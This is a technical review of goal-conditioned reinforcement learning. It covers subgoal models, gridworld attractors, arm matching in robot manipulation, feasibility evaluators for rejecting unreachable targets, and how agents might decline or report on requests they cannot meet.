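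Like the policy in BREEZE, the subgoal model is a diffusion model, so it doesn't have to average different ways to reach a goal. If some trajectories first move the red cube 10 cm and others first move the blue cube 10 cm, a model that averages them predicts a subgoal with both cubes moved 5 cm, which matches neither kind of trajectory. In three-cube scenes, subgoals from an averaging model changed the positions of 2.96 cubes on average, compared with 1.36 for the diffusion model.

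The team tested the agent on modified *OGBench* tasks with more realistic images and cubes in randomly assigned colours. They also changed the success rule so that the agent must reach the goal and keep the objects there. The original benchmark ends an episode as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so an agent could succeed by trying arrangements until one happened to be right.

The agents trained with three cubes. The table shows their success rates with and without subgoals.

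| Cubes in the test | States, no subgoals | States, subgoals | Images, no subgoals | Images, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 97.0% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 94.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 (as in training) | 51.5% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 65.3% | 11.5% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 19.3% | 49.0% | 4.0% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 10.5% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 9.5% |

Both versions use the same low-level policy and value network, so the subgoals account for the gain. But in the experiment by Hyeon and colleagues, even perfect subgoals did not fix a policy whose encoder had merged different goals. On a stacking task with three cubes, the agent with subgoals succeeded about as often (43.5%) as a simpler method, a diffusion model that imitated recorded actions (43.8%). When the test had four cubes, the agent's success rate fell to 28.8% and the imitation model's to 1.5%.

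The subgoal model sometimes makes a mistake specific to scenes with several objects. It copies a cube from both the current image and the goal image, so the subgoal shows the same cube in two places. The arm cannot create this scene, but the value network may fail to reject it because no state in the dataset contains a duplicated cube. Averaging models made this mistake more often, frequently producing subgoals with several copies of a cube.

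### Swaps that success rates hide

For the cube tasks, both *OGBench* and Haramati, Qi and colleagues report only the rate of complete success, not how many cubes the agent placed in failed episodes. *OGBench* already counts unfinished subtasks to compute rewards in its single-task version, so researchers could report that count for goal-conditioned agents too.

Even the share of cubes placed correctly does not show whether the agent swapped two cubes. If the green cube is on its own target, the share is one third whether the red and blue cubes are on each other's targets or never moved. Researchers could tell these cases apart by measuring the distance from each cube to every target. To find out whether the agent had built a familiar arrangement instead, they would also need to compare the final positions with those in the training data.

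## Policies that settle at the wrong state: gridworlds and robot arms

A cube in the wrong place is weak evidence of what a robot was pursuing, because the arm may have carried the cube there or dropped it on the way somewhere else. To tell whether an agent pursued the wrong goal or just failed to reach the right one, researchers need to know where it ends up from many starting points. The most complete record of these endpoints comes from small gridworlds, where trained policies often lead from most cells to the same wrong place. The best-known case on robot arms is an arm that matches its pose to the one in the goal image but leaves the object where it was. In both cases the goals resembled those in training, so neither shows that unfamiliar goals cause policies to settle at the wrong state.

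### What would count as evidence

Suppose a user requests (3,1) and the agent is at (2,2) when time runs out. It may only have been passing through, so the first test is to give it more time and see if it stays. The second is to start it from other positions and see if it still ends up at (2,2), since a policy that has memorised one route will usually end somewhere else when its start moves.

An agent can pass both checks without misreading its goal. For example, it might get stuck in the same corner whatever the user requests. The end state should therefore also change when the request changes, and it should resemble the requested state, as (2,2) does to an encoder that adds the coordinates.

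Research on goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal, offers two useful controls. In their CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end of the level without the coin. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Even agents always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would, so they did not ignore it completely.

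The other control is to score the agent on the goal it seems to be pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with a proxy goal that was never used in training. If the agent scores well on the proxy and badly on the real goal, it still has its skills. For a goal-conditioned agent, the equivalent is to request (3,1) and measure how often it reaches (2,2).

### Following every path to its end

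*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) mapped the complete behaviour of agents trained on small grids. The agent moves up, down, left or right, stays put if a wall blocks it, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Its value network takes the agent's and goal's coordinates as four raw numbers, with no goal encoder.

After training, the agent always makes the move that leads to the cell with the highest estimated value. For a given goal g, each cell s therefore has exactly one next cell, f_g(s). Since the grid is finite, every path eventually returns to a cell it has already visited, and from then on it repeats. The path ends at the goal, at another cell where the agent pushes against a wall forever, or in a loop. Dash calls each of these an attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of cells whose paths lead to it.

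For example, a corridor might have five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with the goal at cell 3 and a policy that steps left from cells 1, 2 and 4 and pushes against the end wall in cell 0. An agent that starts in cell 4 reaches the goal, while one that starts in cell 1 or 2 ends in cell 0. The goal's basin is {3, 4}, or 40% of the corridor, and the basin of cell 0 is {0, 1, 2}, or 60%. Of the four possible starts other than the goal, only cell 4 succeeds, so the success rate is 25%.

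Dash also measures how many of the cells next to the goal lead directly into it:

$$\mathrm{LGS}(g)=\frac{\text{number of neighbours } s \text{ of } g \text{ with } f_g(s)=g}{\text{number of neighbours of } g}$$

This is called local goal support (LGS), and it does not depend on whether the goal was in the training distribution. In the corridor, the goal's neighbours are cells 2 and 4, and only cell 4 leads into the goal, so LGS is 0.5.

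If neither neighbour led into the goal, LGS would be 0 and the agent could never reach the goal from any other cell, because every route must pass through a neighbour. But an LGS of 1 does not guarantee success. If the agent stepped right from cell 2 instead, both neighbours would lead into the goal, but cells 0 and 1 would still lead to the wall and half of the starts would fail.

The basins also show whether failures share an end point. In the original corridor, all three failing starts end in cell 0. If cell 1 stepped right instead, an agent starting in cell 1 or 2 would move back and forth between those cells forever, and only an agent starting in cell 0 would end there. Success and LGS would be unchanged, but the failures would have two end points instead of one.

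### How often another state captures the agent

In the main experiment, Dash trained 20 agents on an 8 × 8 grid with temporal-difference learning, which bootstraps from the estimated value of the next state. The agents succeeded on 44% of start-goal pairs on average, but identically configured runs ranged from 26% to 67%. With Monte Carlo learning, which uses the return of the whole episode instead, the range was 8% to 35%.

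Local goal support (LGS) identified most of the low-success goals, which Dash defined as those the agent reached from fewer than a quarter of the starts. Dash flagged every goal with an LGS of 0.5 or less. Of the flagged goals, 92.1% were low-success (precision), and they included 92.9% of all low-success goals (recall). Calculating LGS takes at most four policy decisions per goal, while a full test requires a path from each of the 63 other cells.

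An LGS of 0 guarantees failure, but it accounted for only 17.1% of the low-success goals. For the rest, the agent could enter the goal from at least one neighbouring cell but seldom reached such a cell. Even with full local support (an LGS of 1), 34 goals away from the edges had success rates below 75%, averaging 59%.

The next table shows the outcomes for goals in each setting, as percentages of all combinations of goal and training run. A goal is "captured" if at least half of the cells lead to a single wrong attractor, and more lead there than to the goal. A goal is "dominant" if at least 75% of the cells lead to it. A goal is "split" if the cells are divided among several attractors and no wrong attractor has half of them.

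| Setting | Captured | Split | Dominant | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, temporal-difference | 50.8% | 9.4% | 34.1% | 5.8% |
| 8 × 8, more training goals at the edges | 54.8% | 4.5% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 × 8, Monte Carlo | 46.4% | 42.3% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 8 × 8 with a narrow passage | 36.7% | 49.3% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| 12 × 12, temporal-difference | 64.9% | 23.4% | 9.6% | 2.1% |

Across all settings, paths from an average of 73% of the cells in a captured case led to the same wrong attractor, and the agent reached the requested goal from only 7% of starts.

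Neighbouring goals could have very different outcomes. In one run, the agent reached the goal (3,4) from every cell. When the goal was (4,3), most paths ended in a loop in the upper part of the grid, and when it was (7,3), the agent never reached it.

### Did the agents pursue a wrong goal?

These results pass the first two checks, since the agent stays at the wrong end point and arrives there from many starts, but they do not settle the third. Dash shows the attractors on maps of individual goals but does not summarise how far they are from the requested goals, or whether the agent ends up in the same loop for many different goals. The loop would be a trap if it stayed in one place whatever the goal, but if it moved with the requested goal, that would be better evidence that the agent had misread the goal.

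Some of the loops may come from how the agent chooses its last step. At a cell next to the goal, it compares the estimated value of the goal cell with the values of the other cells it could enter. But each episode ends at the goal and none starts there, so the updates Dash describes never train the goal cell's value. The correct value is 1 for a cell one step from the goal and 0.99 for a cell two steps away. If the network's estimate for the goal cell is 0.95, the agent steps back to a cell worth 0.99, returns to one worth 1, and repeats this forever.

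That agent would have an LGS of 0 and a success rate of 0% even though it had learned almost all the values correctly and stayed within two steps of the goal. Adding the immediate reward when comparing moves would avoid this failure. It isn't clear how many of the reported failures have this cause, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that other goal-conditioned agents fail as often.

Each agent also trained for only 500 episodes, with one network update per episode, so each of the 64 goals was the target about eight times. The test covered 4,032 start-goal pairs. More training might remove many of the wrong attractors.

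The study is a single-author preprint on small, deterministic grids. Training could draw any free cell as a goal, including every goal used in testing. In one comparison, Dash drew each edge goal about three times as often as each interior goal. Overall success hardly changed (46%, compared with 44%), and wrong attractors remained common. The study shows how a policy can settle at the wrong state, but it provides no evidence that unfamiliar goals make this more likely.

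### Arms that match the picture and leave the object

A goal image usually shows the robot's arm as well as the object it should move. If the arm takes up more of the image than the object does, an agent can nearly match the goal image by moving only the arm. Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) call this the arm matching problem in *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*. In one simulated task, the robot must push a green block and then open a drawer. They report that earlier methods moved the arm to its position in the goal image but left the block where it was.

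This looks like wrong-goal pursuit, because the arm's final pose matches the one in the requested state. But the measurements are of value estimates, not of how often arms behaved this way. In one example, the gripper was in the right position but the object was not. GC-IQL, an offline method that learns from recorded actions, gave this scene a high value, as if the task were complete, while the contrastive agent gave it a low value.

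The second piece of evidence comes from a single successful trajectory, along which the contrastive agent's value estimates rose throughout. The estimates of a GC-IQL agent, which received compressed images from a separately trained network, fell as the arm went to pick up the block and rose again as it approached its final position. An agent that followed those estimates would have little reason to leave the arm's goal pose, even though it must do so to move the block. The pose would act much like one of Dash's attractors.

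Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that contrastive training corrects this mistake because it concentrates on confusing examples. When the critic compares a state and action with a random goal, the size of the correction is proportional to σ(f), the probability of a match given the critic's score f. A random goal with a score of 2 has σ(f) = 0.88, and one with a score of −2 has 0.12, so the mistaken match gets a correction about seven times as strong. The stronger correction can separate two scenes with the same arm pose only if such pairs occur in training.

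Their agent did perform better on a real robot. It succeeded in six of ten trials on each of two tasks, moving a spoon and pushing a can, while the two comparison methods made no progress on either. The objects' starting and target positions were new, but the training data covered the same kitchen scene and many similar movements. The trials therefore tested new positions, but not goals from a region deliberately excluded from training. The comparison also does not show how many of the other methods' failures were due to arm matching.

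### Why image distance favours the arm

More recent measurements come from planners, which have no trained goal-conditioned policy. They use a world model, a network that predicts how an image's embedding will change after an action. They try many action sequences in the model and choose the one whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal image's.

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared how much the positions of the robot's hand and the object affect this distance. Across nine simulated tasks with objects, they moved the hand 5 cm from its goal position while leaving the object in place, then did the reverse. The misplaced hand added between 2.6 and 14 times as much to the distance as the misplaced object.

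Suppose the ratio is 8. A scene with the hand in place and the object untouched and off target then has a penalty of 1, while a scene with the object in place and the hand 5 cm away has a penalty of 8. The completed task has a penalty of 0, but a planner that searches only a few moves ahead may not find it, in which case it selects the scene where the object has not moved.

With this distance, the planner solved none of 72 object tasks, even when it used the simulator itself to predict each action's outcome, so errors in the world model cannot explain the failure. When Sakib and colleagues instead gave the planner a frame from 20 steps ahead in a successful demonstration as its goal, it solved 65 of the 72 with the same distance. Matching the arm's next few poses made the planner push the object along the demonstrated path.

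The embeddings still contained the object's position, which a simple linear model could recover, but the distance gave that information too little weight. An encoder can therefore distinguish two goals well and still lead to arm matching, depending on how the agent compares the embeddings.

In a separate task, a planner had to push a T-shaped block to a position 150 steps away. It succeeded 5% of the time, and often stopped the pusher and left the block behind. A method that chose nearby targets along recorded trajectories raised success to 71%. All the test goals came from recorded episodes held out of the planner's data, so these results are further evidence about familiar kinds of goals.

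### Leaving the arm out of the request

One remedy is to ignore the robot when comparing images. *Know Thyself* (2021) tested this with five goal images that showed a human arm pushing an object. A robot cannot make its arm look human, so it could not match the whole image. A planner that ignored the pixels showing an arm achieved all five goals, while one that compared every pixel achieved none. Five images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the planners differed only in how they scored their plans, so the scoring probably explains the difference.

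*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) replaces the full goal observation with the object's target pose, which a network converts into a goal embedding. The arm can finish anywhere. When the network also received the current state, at least one version of it matched planning with the full goal observation in every test. On a cube task where the arm's final position was free, removing the current state lowered success by up to 10 percentage points. The method also matched full observations for targets outside its training distribution, which suggests that leaving irrelevant detail out of a goal can make it easier to generalize to new ones.

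### Wrong drawers and wrong fruit

Some robot studies record which wrong outcome occurred. *Zero-Shot Robot Manipulation from Passive Human Videos* (2023) describes a model that receives a goal image and plans a movement. In about 40% of its failures, the robot made a plausible movement that achieved something else, such as opening the bottom drawer when the image showed the top one open. This is close to wrong-goal pursuit, because the robot completed a task that resembled the requested one. However, the analysis does not separate goals inside the training distribution from goals outside it, so it does not test the effect of novelty.

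Other image-goal failures come from imprecise movement. In *Extremum Flow Matching for Offline Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a humanoid robot had to put a pot on a kitchen tray and close a door. It succeeded 30% of the time, mainly because its hand was not precise enough to grasp objects and handle the door. A low success rate with this cause is not evidence that the robot misinterpreted the goal.

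The pattern of errors can help separate the two. *MESA* (2026) recorded which objects robot policies handled by mistake. A model called π0.5 repeatedly made the same few mistakes, such as taking a peach or a tomato instead of an apple. A weaker diffusion policy spread its mistakes across many objects, as if grabbing at random. Yet π0.5 completed the wrong task more often, probably because it was better at grasping and placing whatever it chose. A more skilled robot can therefore complete more wrong tasks without being worse at identifying the right one.

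Automatic judges can also exaggerate the problem. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports 611 recorded attempts, of which 519 failed and 157 were labelled as involving the wrong object, about 30% of the failures. The sample was used to test automatic judges and may not represent how often robots make this mistake. Gemini 3.1 put 257 of the same attempts in that category, including 49 in which the robot had chosen the right object but failed to grasp it.

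No published study appears to have given goal-conditioned agents goals outside the range they were trained on and systematically recorded which wrong states they reached. Brown and Young recorded which objects their agents pursued in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but those agents did not take a goal as input. Yang and colleagues excluded whole regions of goals but did not record final positions.

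Researchers could run the missing experiment on Dash's grid, where training an agent takes only minutes on an ordinary processor. They could train one group of agents without any goals in one quarter of the grid, while still letting them walk through it, then give them each excluded goal from every starting cell and track their paths. A second group, trained on all the goals, would show which failures occur even when the goals are familiar. If only the first group's paths converged on familiar goals near the excluded quarter, and the end points changed with the requested goal, that would be direct evidence that unfamiliar goals cause agents to pursue the wrong goal.

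## Rejecting unreachable targets: the sword-and-shield experiments

The agents in Dash's grids had no way to decline a goal, so they kept moving even when every path led to the wrong loop. An agent could avoid some of these failures by first estimating feasibility, the probability that its policy reaches the goal from the current state within a time limit. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao and colleagues trained a network to make this estimate and added it to three planning agents. All three performed better with it, two of them on layouts they had never seen. However, the agents generated their own targets, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about goals a person might request.

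### Reachable, nonexistent and blocked targets

The main test is a grid game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. The agent moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends if it steps on a lava square or meets the monster without both items. The agent cannot drop an item after picking it up.

A planning agent imagines future boards and uses them as targets. Zhao and colleagues divide these targets into three kinds, which can be called reachable, nonexistent and blocked:

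- A reachable target is a state that some policy can reach from the current one, such as the agent standing next to the shield.
- A nonexistent target is not a state of the game at all. For example, the imagined board may have no agent on it.
- A blocked target is a real state that no policy can reach from the current one. Once the agent has the sword, every board on which it has no sword is blocked.

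A blocked target may have been reachable one step earlier. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls it "goal loss" when an action takes the environment from a state where the goal is achievable to one where it is not. The probability of avoiding goal loss is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step, so an agent with a 2% risk per step has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without losing the goal. If a user asks for a board on which the agent has no sword, the agent must check feasibility before it picks the sword up, because checking afterwards is too late.

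### Estimating the number of steps

The new network, called the evaluator, estimates D(s, g), the number of steps the agent's policy needs to get from state s to target g. For each recorded step from s to s′, training moves the estimate towards:

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s' \text{ satisfies } g\\ \infty & \text{if the episode ends at } s' \text{ without satisfying } g\\ 1+D(s',g) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

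This is bootstrapping, but without the maximum over actions that inflates values in Q-learning. Suppose the evaluator wrongly estimates that a board without the sword is 3 steps away from every state in which the agent has the sword. No recorded step reaches that board, so each round of updates adds 1 to the estimate, which rises to 4, then 5. The rule corrects the mistake without anyone labelling the target as impossible, but it can do so directly only for pairs of states and targets that occur in training.

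The evaluator outputs a histogram with 16 bins, because an average number of steps wouldn't show, for example, that a policy reaches a target in 3 steps half the time and never reaches it otherwise. The first 15 bins give the probabilities of reaching the target in exactly 1, 2, and so on up to 15 steps, and the last covers everything longer, including never. If the histogram for the next state has 60% at 2 steps and 40% in the last bin, the update moves the current state's histogram towards 60% at 3 steps and 40% in the last bin.

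Feasibility within a time limit of τ steps is the sum of the bins up to τ:

$$P(D\le\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}P(D=t)$$

Here is an illustrative histogram for one state and one target:

| Steps to the target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–15 | 16 or more, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 8% | 5% | 30% |

Whether the agent should accept this target depends on how the target will be used. Dyna, one of the three agents, imagines the state that would follow a single action and updates its values as if that step had happened. It discards the update if the imagined state's feasibility within one step is below 5%, as it is here, at 2%. A planner that allows five steps to reach a subgoal would get a feasibility of 2 + 10 + 25 + 20 + 8 = 65%, and might reasonably accept the same target.

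The evaluator's last bin includes both distant targets and impossible ones. On a 12 × 12 board, opposite corners are at least 22 steps apart, so the evaluator puts a reachable far corner in the same bin as an impossible target, such as a board with no agent on it. A planner can avoid this problem by choosing nearer subgoals, but a user may want the far corner itself.

### Training on targets the agent never reached

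Hindsight relabeling often uses only states that come later in the same episode. Every target is then reachable from its paired state, so the evaluator gets no examples of impossible targets. Relabeling with any state from the episode adds some impossible targets, because the agent may be unable to return to earlier states, but it does not cover all of them.

The two items divide the game's states into four groups: neither item, sword only, shield only and both. Since the agent cannot drop an item, 7 of the 12 possible changes from one group to another are impossible. An episode in which the agent takes the sword first can provide examples of three of them:

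- from both items to neither
- from both items to sword only
- from sword only to neither

Episodes in which the agent takes the shield first add two more changes, from both items to shield only and from shield only to neither. The remaining two changes are from sword only to shield only and the reverse. No episode contains both sword-only and shield-only states, so same-episode relabeling never pairs them.

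Cross-episode relabeling can fill this gap by pairing a state with a target from another episode on the same layout. It also pairs states that are reachable from each other but too far apart to occur in one short episode. It cannot supply nonexistent targets, because no episode contains one. To supply them, Zhao and colleagues take a recorded step and replace its target with one from the agent's generator, the network that produces imagined boards. They do this during training, so the examples change as the generator does.

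The default mixture starts with two thirds same-episode targets and one third cross-episode targets, then replaces a quarter of all targets with generated ones, which leaves 50% same-episode, 25% cross-episode and 25% generated. Same-episode targets get the largest share because nearby reachable targets matter most when the agent chooses its next subgoal, and every distant or impossible example leaves less training for them.

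The evaluator therefore trains on the kinds of targets that its own agent is likely to propose, but a user may request other kinds. For example, if the generator sometimes produces boards with no agent but never boards with two monsters, the evaluator never trains directly on two-monster targets, and its estimate for such a request depends on how the network generalises.

### Skipper, LEAP and Dyna

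In the main experiments, the team trained each agent on 50 fixed layouts for 1.5 million steps, repeating the training with 20 random seeds. They then tested Skipper and LEAP on 20 new layouts at each of four lava densities, two below the training density and two above. The agent always started without the sword or the shield, at the edge farthest from the monster. The grids were small enough for the team to calculate the true distances and compare them with the evaluator's estimates.

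Skipper builds a graph of imagined states and plans a route through it. About 3% of its targets were nonexistent and 5% were blocked. Skipper keeps about 24 candidate targets in its graph for this game, so if 8% of targets are unreachable and the errors are independent, about 86% of graphs contain at least one unreachable target. The evaluator's estimates should disconnect such targets from the graph.

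With the evaluator, Skipper's estimates for both kinds of unreachable target became much more accurate. Skipper chose these targets less often and succeeded more often on new layouts. The paper presents these comparisons mainly as learning curves, which show the direction of the effect more reliably than its exact size.

LEAP plans a single chain of subgoals, so one impossible subgoal ruins the plan. At the same 8% rate, about 22% of chains with three subgoals would contain an impossible one. The search may raise this share, because LEAP compares hundreds of chains and favours those it estimates to be shortest. A chain through an impossible state can look like a shortcut. On 12 × 12 boards, LEAP failed so often that the results were hard to analyse, so the team used 8 × 8 boards instead. There, the evaluator reduced the number of impossible subgoals and improved success on new layouts.

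The team also tested a simpler game in which the agent starts with both items and only has to cross the lava. Some targets in this game are nonexistent, but none are blocked. The evaluator again helped both agents, and LEAP gained more than it had in the sword-and-shield game.

The default mixture was a compromise, as the best mixture varied by agent and game. Skipper did best on new layouts of the sword-and-shield game, where blocked targets were the main problem, with an equal mixture of same-episode and cross-episode targets. In the simpler game, it did best with a mixture of same-episode and generated targets. Same-episode and generated targets were also best for LEAP in the sword-and-shield game, probably because they made its estimates for reachable subgoals more accurate. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better knowledge of reachable targets, and the experiments do not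 show how much comes from rejecting unreachable ones.

For Dyna, rejecting imagined steps made the value estimates more accurate and improved performance on the 50 training layouts. Zhao (2025) explains in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the team did not test Dyna on new layouts because the design of such agents makes them generalise less well. The result is therefore evidence about more stable learning, not about how agents handle unfamiliar goals. The team also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent for more complex environments, but lacked the computing power to produce results.

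### A likelihood penalty on imagined subgoals

LEAP originally had its own way of avoiding impossible subgoals. In *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019) present LEAP, which they designed for goals given as images. Its value network estimates how close the policy would get to a goal in a given number of steps. The researchers warn that these estimates are reasonable only for goals that resemble the training states, and that a search over pixels can easily produce goals that do not.

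In one test, the planner searched over pixels directly. It chose subgoal images that got good value estimates but did not show any possible state. This is the same kind of error as choosing an overrated action, except that the search is over goals.

LEAP avoids this by searching over short codes instead. An image model learns to turn each image into a code z and back again, and its training makes the codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution. LEAP then chooses K subgoal codes that minimise:

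$$\big\|\vec V\big\|-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(z_k)$$

The vector V lists the estimated shortfall on each leg of the route from the current state, through each subgoal in turn, to the goal. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises unlikely codes. For a standard normal distribution, this penalty grows with the square of the code's length. Apart from a constant, it is 0.5λ for a code of length 1 and 8λ for one of length 4.

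LEAP scores a plan by its largest shortfall on any leg instead of the sum. Suppose one plan has shortfalls of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another has 0.4 on each of its four legs. The first has the smaller sum, 1.2 against 1.6, but its last leg will probably fail. The largest-shortfall rule correctly selects the second plan. Nasiriany and colleagues found that this rule also worked better in practice.

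On a task in which a robot arm had to push a puck and then move its hand elsewhere, LEAP got the puck to within 10 cm of its target after 400,000 training steps, while the next best method needed five times as many. The test used difficult pairs of start and goal, but training had used random starts and goals from the same environment, so the result is evidence about long tasks with familiar kinds of goals.

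The likelihood penalty can help with nonexistent targets but not with blocked ones, because it depends only on the imagined image. A board without the sword gets the same penalty whether or not the agent already has it. LEAP relies on its value network to detect that the board is blocked. Zhao and colleagues say that LEAP's estimates and similar ones in other planners are often wrong for unreachable targets, so they added a separate evaluator.

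### Density and disagreement

A density estimate, which measures how common a goal is in the training data, has the same weakness. If the agent has no sword in 60% of the recorded boards, a board like that has a high density even when it is blocked. A reachable corner that the agent has rarely visited has a low density. An agent that rejected low-density goals would therefore decline the corner and accept the blocked board.

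Another option is to train several networks and reject a goal when their estimates disagree. If the networks take the current state as an input, they could in principle detect when a familiar state and a familiar goal form an unfamiliar pair. But networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake. For example, the value network that Kang and colleagues studied overrated places just across a wall from the goal. Five such networks might all estimate the feasibility of crossing the wall at 84% to 86%, and checking for disagreement would then miss the error.

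Disagreement between networks is useful for more than refusal, and GOAT, for example, uses it to weight training. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose what an agent practises. The agent trains several forward networks and looks for behaviour on which the networks' value estimates differ most. This made training more efficient in several simulated control environments. An agent that always refused when its networks disagreed would avoid the experience this method seeks.

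All the forward networks in their method share one backward network, B, which turns a goal into a code. If each had its own backward network, two pairs of networks could make the same predictions with different vectors. For example, F = (1, 0) with B = (1, 0) and F = (0, 1) with B = (0, 1) both give an inner product of 1. Disagreement between the two forward vectors would then not measure uncertainty.

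However, the shared network can make disagreement an unreliable basis for refusing goals. Suppose B gives a new goal the same code as a familiar one. Every forward network then receives the same input for both goals. If their value estimates for the familiar goal are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, they will be the same for the new one, and this close agreement will not reveal that the goal is new. Armengol Urpí and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the design.

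Other methods that rely on a merged code fail in the same way. With the encoder x + y from the diagonal example, (3,1) has the same code as the training goal (2,2), so a density estimate would rate it as familiar. A feasibility evaluator that receives only the code would also rate (3,1) as reachable, because the agent can reach (2,2). To detect the problem, the agent needs a check that uses the original request, such as comparing the coordinates it expects to reach with the coordinates the user gave.

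Zhao argues that rejecting bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. This is plausible when the bad target is unreachable, as it often was in the grid experiments. In CoinRun, though, the agent ran to the end of the level, which was reachable, so a feasibility check would not have rejected it.

### Unfamiliar does not mean infeasible

A goal can be familiar or unfamiliar, and reachable or unreachable, in any combination:

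| | Reachable from here | Unreachable from here |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A shelf the robot has often used | A board without the sword, when the agent already has it |
| Unfamiliar | A spot on the untrained side of a table | A board with no agent on it |

An agent that refuses every unfamiliar goal cannot generalise to any of them. GOAT, for example, nearly always reached goals on the untrained side of the table but usually failed to slide a puck beyond the training distance. A rule that refused every goal outside the training region would refuse both tasks and give up nearly certain success on the first. A good feasibility estimate would distinguish the two tasks, but it would have to generalise to those goals just as the policy does.

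A low estimate can also mean that the agent lacks a skill, not that the goal is impossible. The evaluator predicts what the current policy will achieve, but a target counts as reachable if any policy could achieve it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) separates these cases by comparing an agent's chance of achieving a goal with that of the best possible agent. A 40% success rate is poor if the best agent would succeed 95% of the time, but good if the best agent would succeed only 42% of the time. Researchers can calculate the best possible result in the grid game. A household robot has no such figure, so it can't tell from a low estimate alone whether more practice would help.

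If an agent rejects every goal that its current policy fails to reach during training, it never practises those goals and its estimates for them stay low. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* uses the mismatch between the original goal and the actual outcome as negative feedback in training. This feedback can teach an agent which actions did not work, but even many failed attempts do not prove that a goal is unreachable.

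### Declining a person's request

When a planner rejects a subgoal that it generated itself, it can generate another or explore at random. Dyna can skip an update. None of these is an adequate response to a person's request. If the agent silently replaces (3,1) with (2,2) because (2,2) is easier to reach, it still pursues the wrong goal, which the check was meant to prevent.

The agent could instead report that it expects to fail and ask for another goal. It could suggest the nearest goal it can reach and wait for approval before acting. If a failed attempt would do no harm, it could offer to try for a limited time. For a goal it might learn to reach, it could ask permission to practise.

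How sure the agent should be before it acts depends on the cost of failure. Suppose success is worth 1, a failed attempt costs c, and declining is worth 0. With a feasibility of p, an attempt is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so it is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If c is 0.05, the threshold is about 5%. If failure is four times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 80%. A target with a feasibility of 65%, like the one in the histogram, is worth trying in the first case but not in the second. Dyna's 5% threshold suits imagined updates that it can easily discard, but it would be much too low for a robot carrying boiling water.

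The agent would also be more useful if it could explain why it rejected a goal. The evaluator's last bin combines goals that are too far away, blocked or nonexistent, and each needs a different reply. A user can give the agent more time for a distant goal, or restart the game to make a blocked one reachable again, but neither helps with a board that cannot exist.

*MAGELLAN* (2025), which studies language-model agents that choose their own goals, shows that goals can be unreachable for varied reasons. Its goals are instructions such as "grasp the rabbit", paired with the objects in a scene, and 80% of them are impossible. Some are obviously impossible, such as grasping a rabbit when the scene has none. Others take several steps of reasoning to rule out. For example, the agent may be unable to grow a coyote because it first needs to grow a herbivore, and there is no plant to feed one. An agent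 that could identify the missing plant could ask the user for it.

### How to test whether an agent declines well

*MAGELLAN* predicts where the agent will make learning progress so that it can choose what to practise, not whether to accept a user's goal. Zhao and colleagues measured errors in the expected number of steps and how often agents chose impossible targets, but they did not report calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match success rates. If a calibrated evaluator gives many goals a feasibility of 70%, the agent should reach about 70% of them. Tests of calibration and abstention on goals that people request, including goals deliberately kept out of training, appear to be missing from the 2025 and 2026 literature.

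An evaluator can be calibrated and still be unable to tell possible requests from impossible ones. If 80% of a user's requests are impossible and the agent achieves all the others, an evaluator that always predicts a 20% chance of success is perfectly calibrated. An agent that refused every request would decide correctly 80% of the time but never do anything useful. A fair test would therefore report how often the agent refuses feasible goals and how often it accepts impossible ones, separately for familiar and unfamiliar goals. It would also include pairs of goals that the encoder merges, since a confident estimate for one may describe the other.
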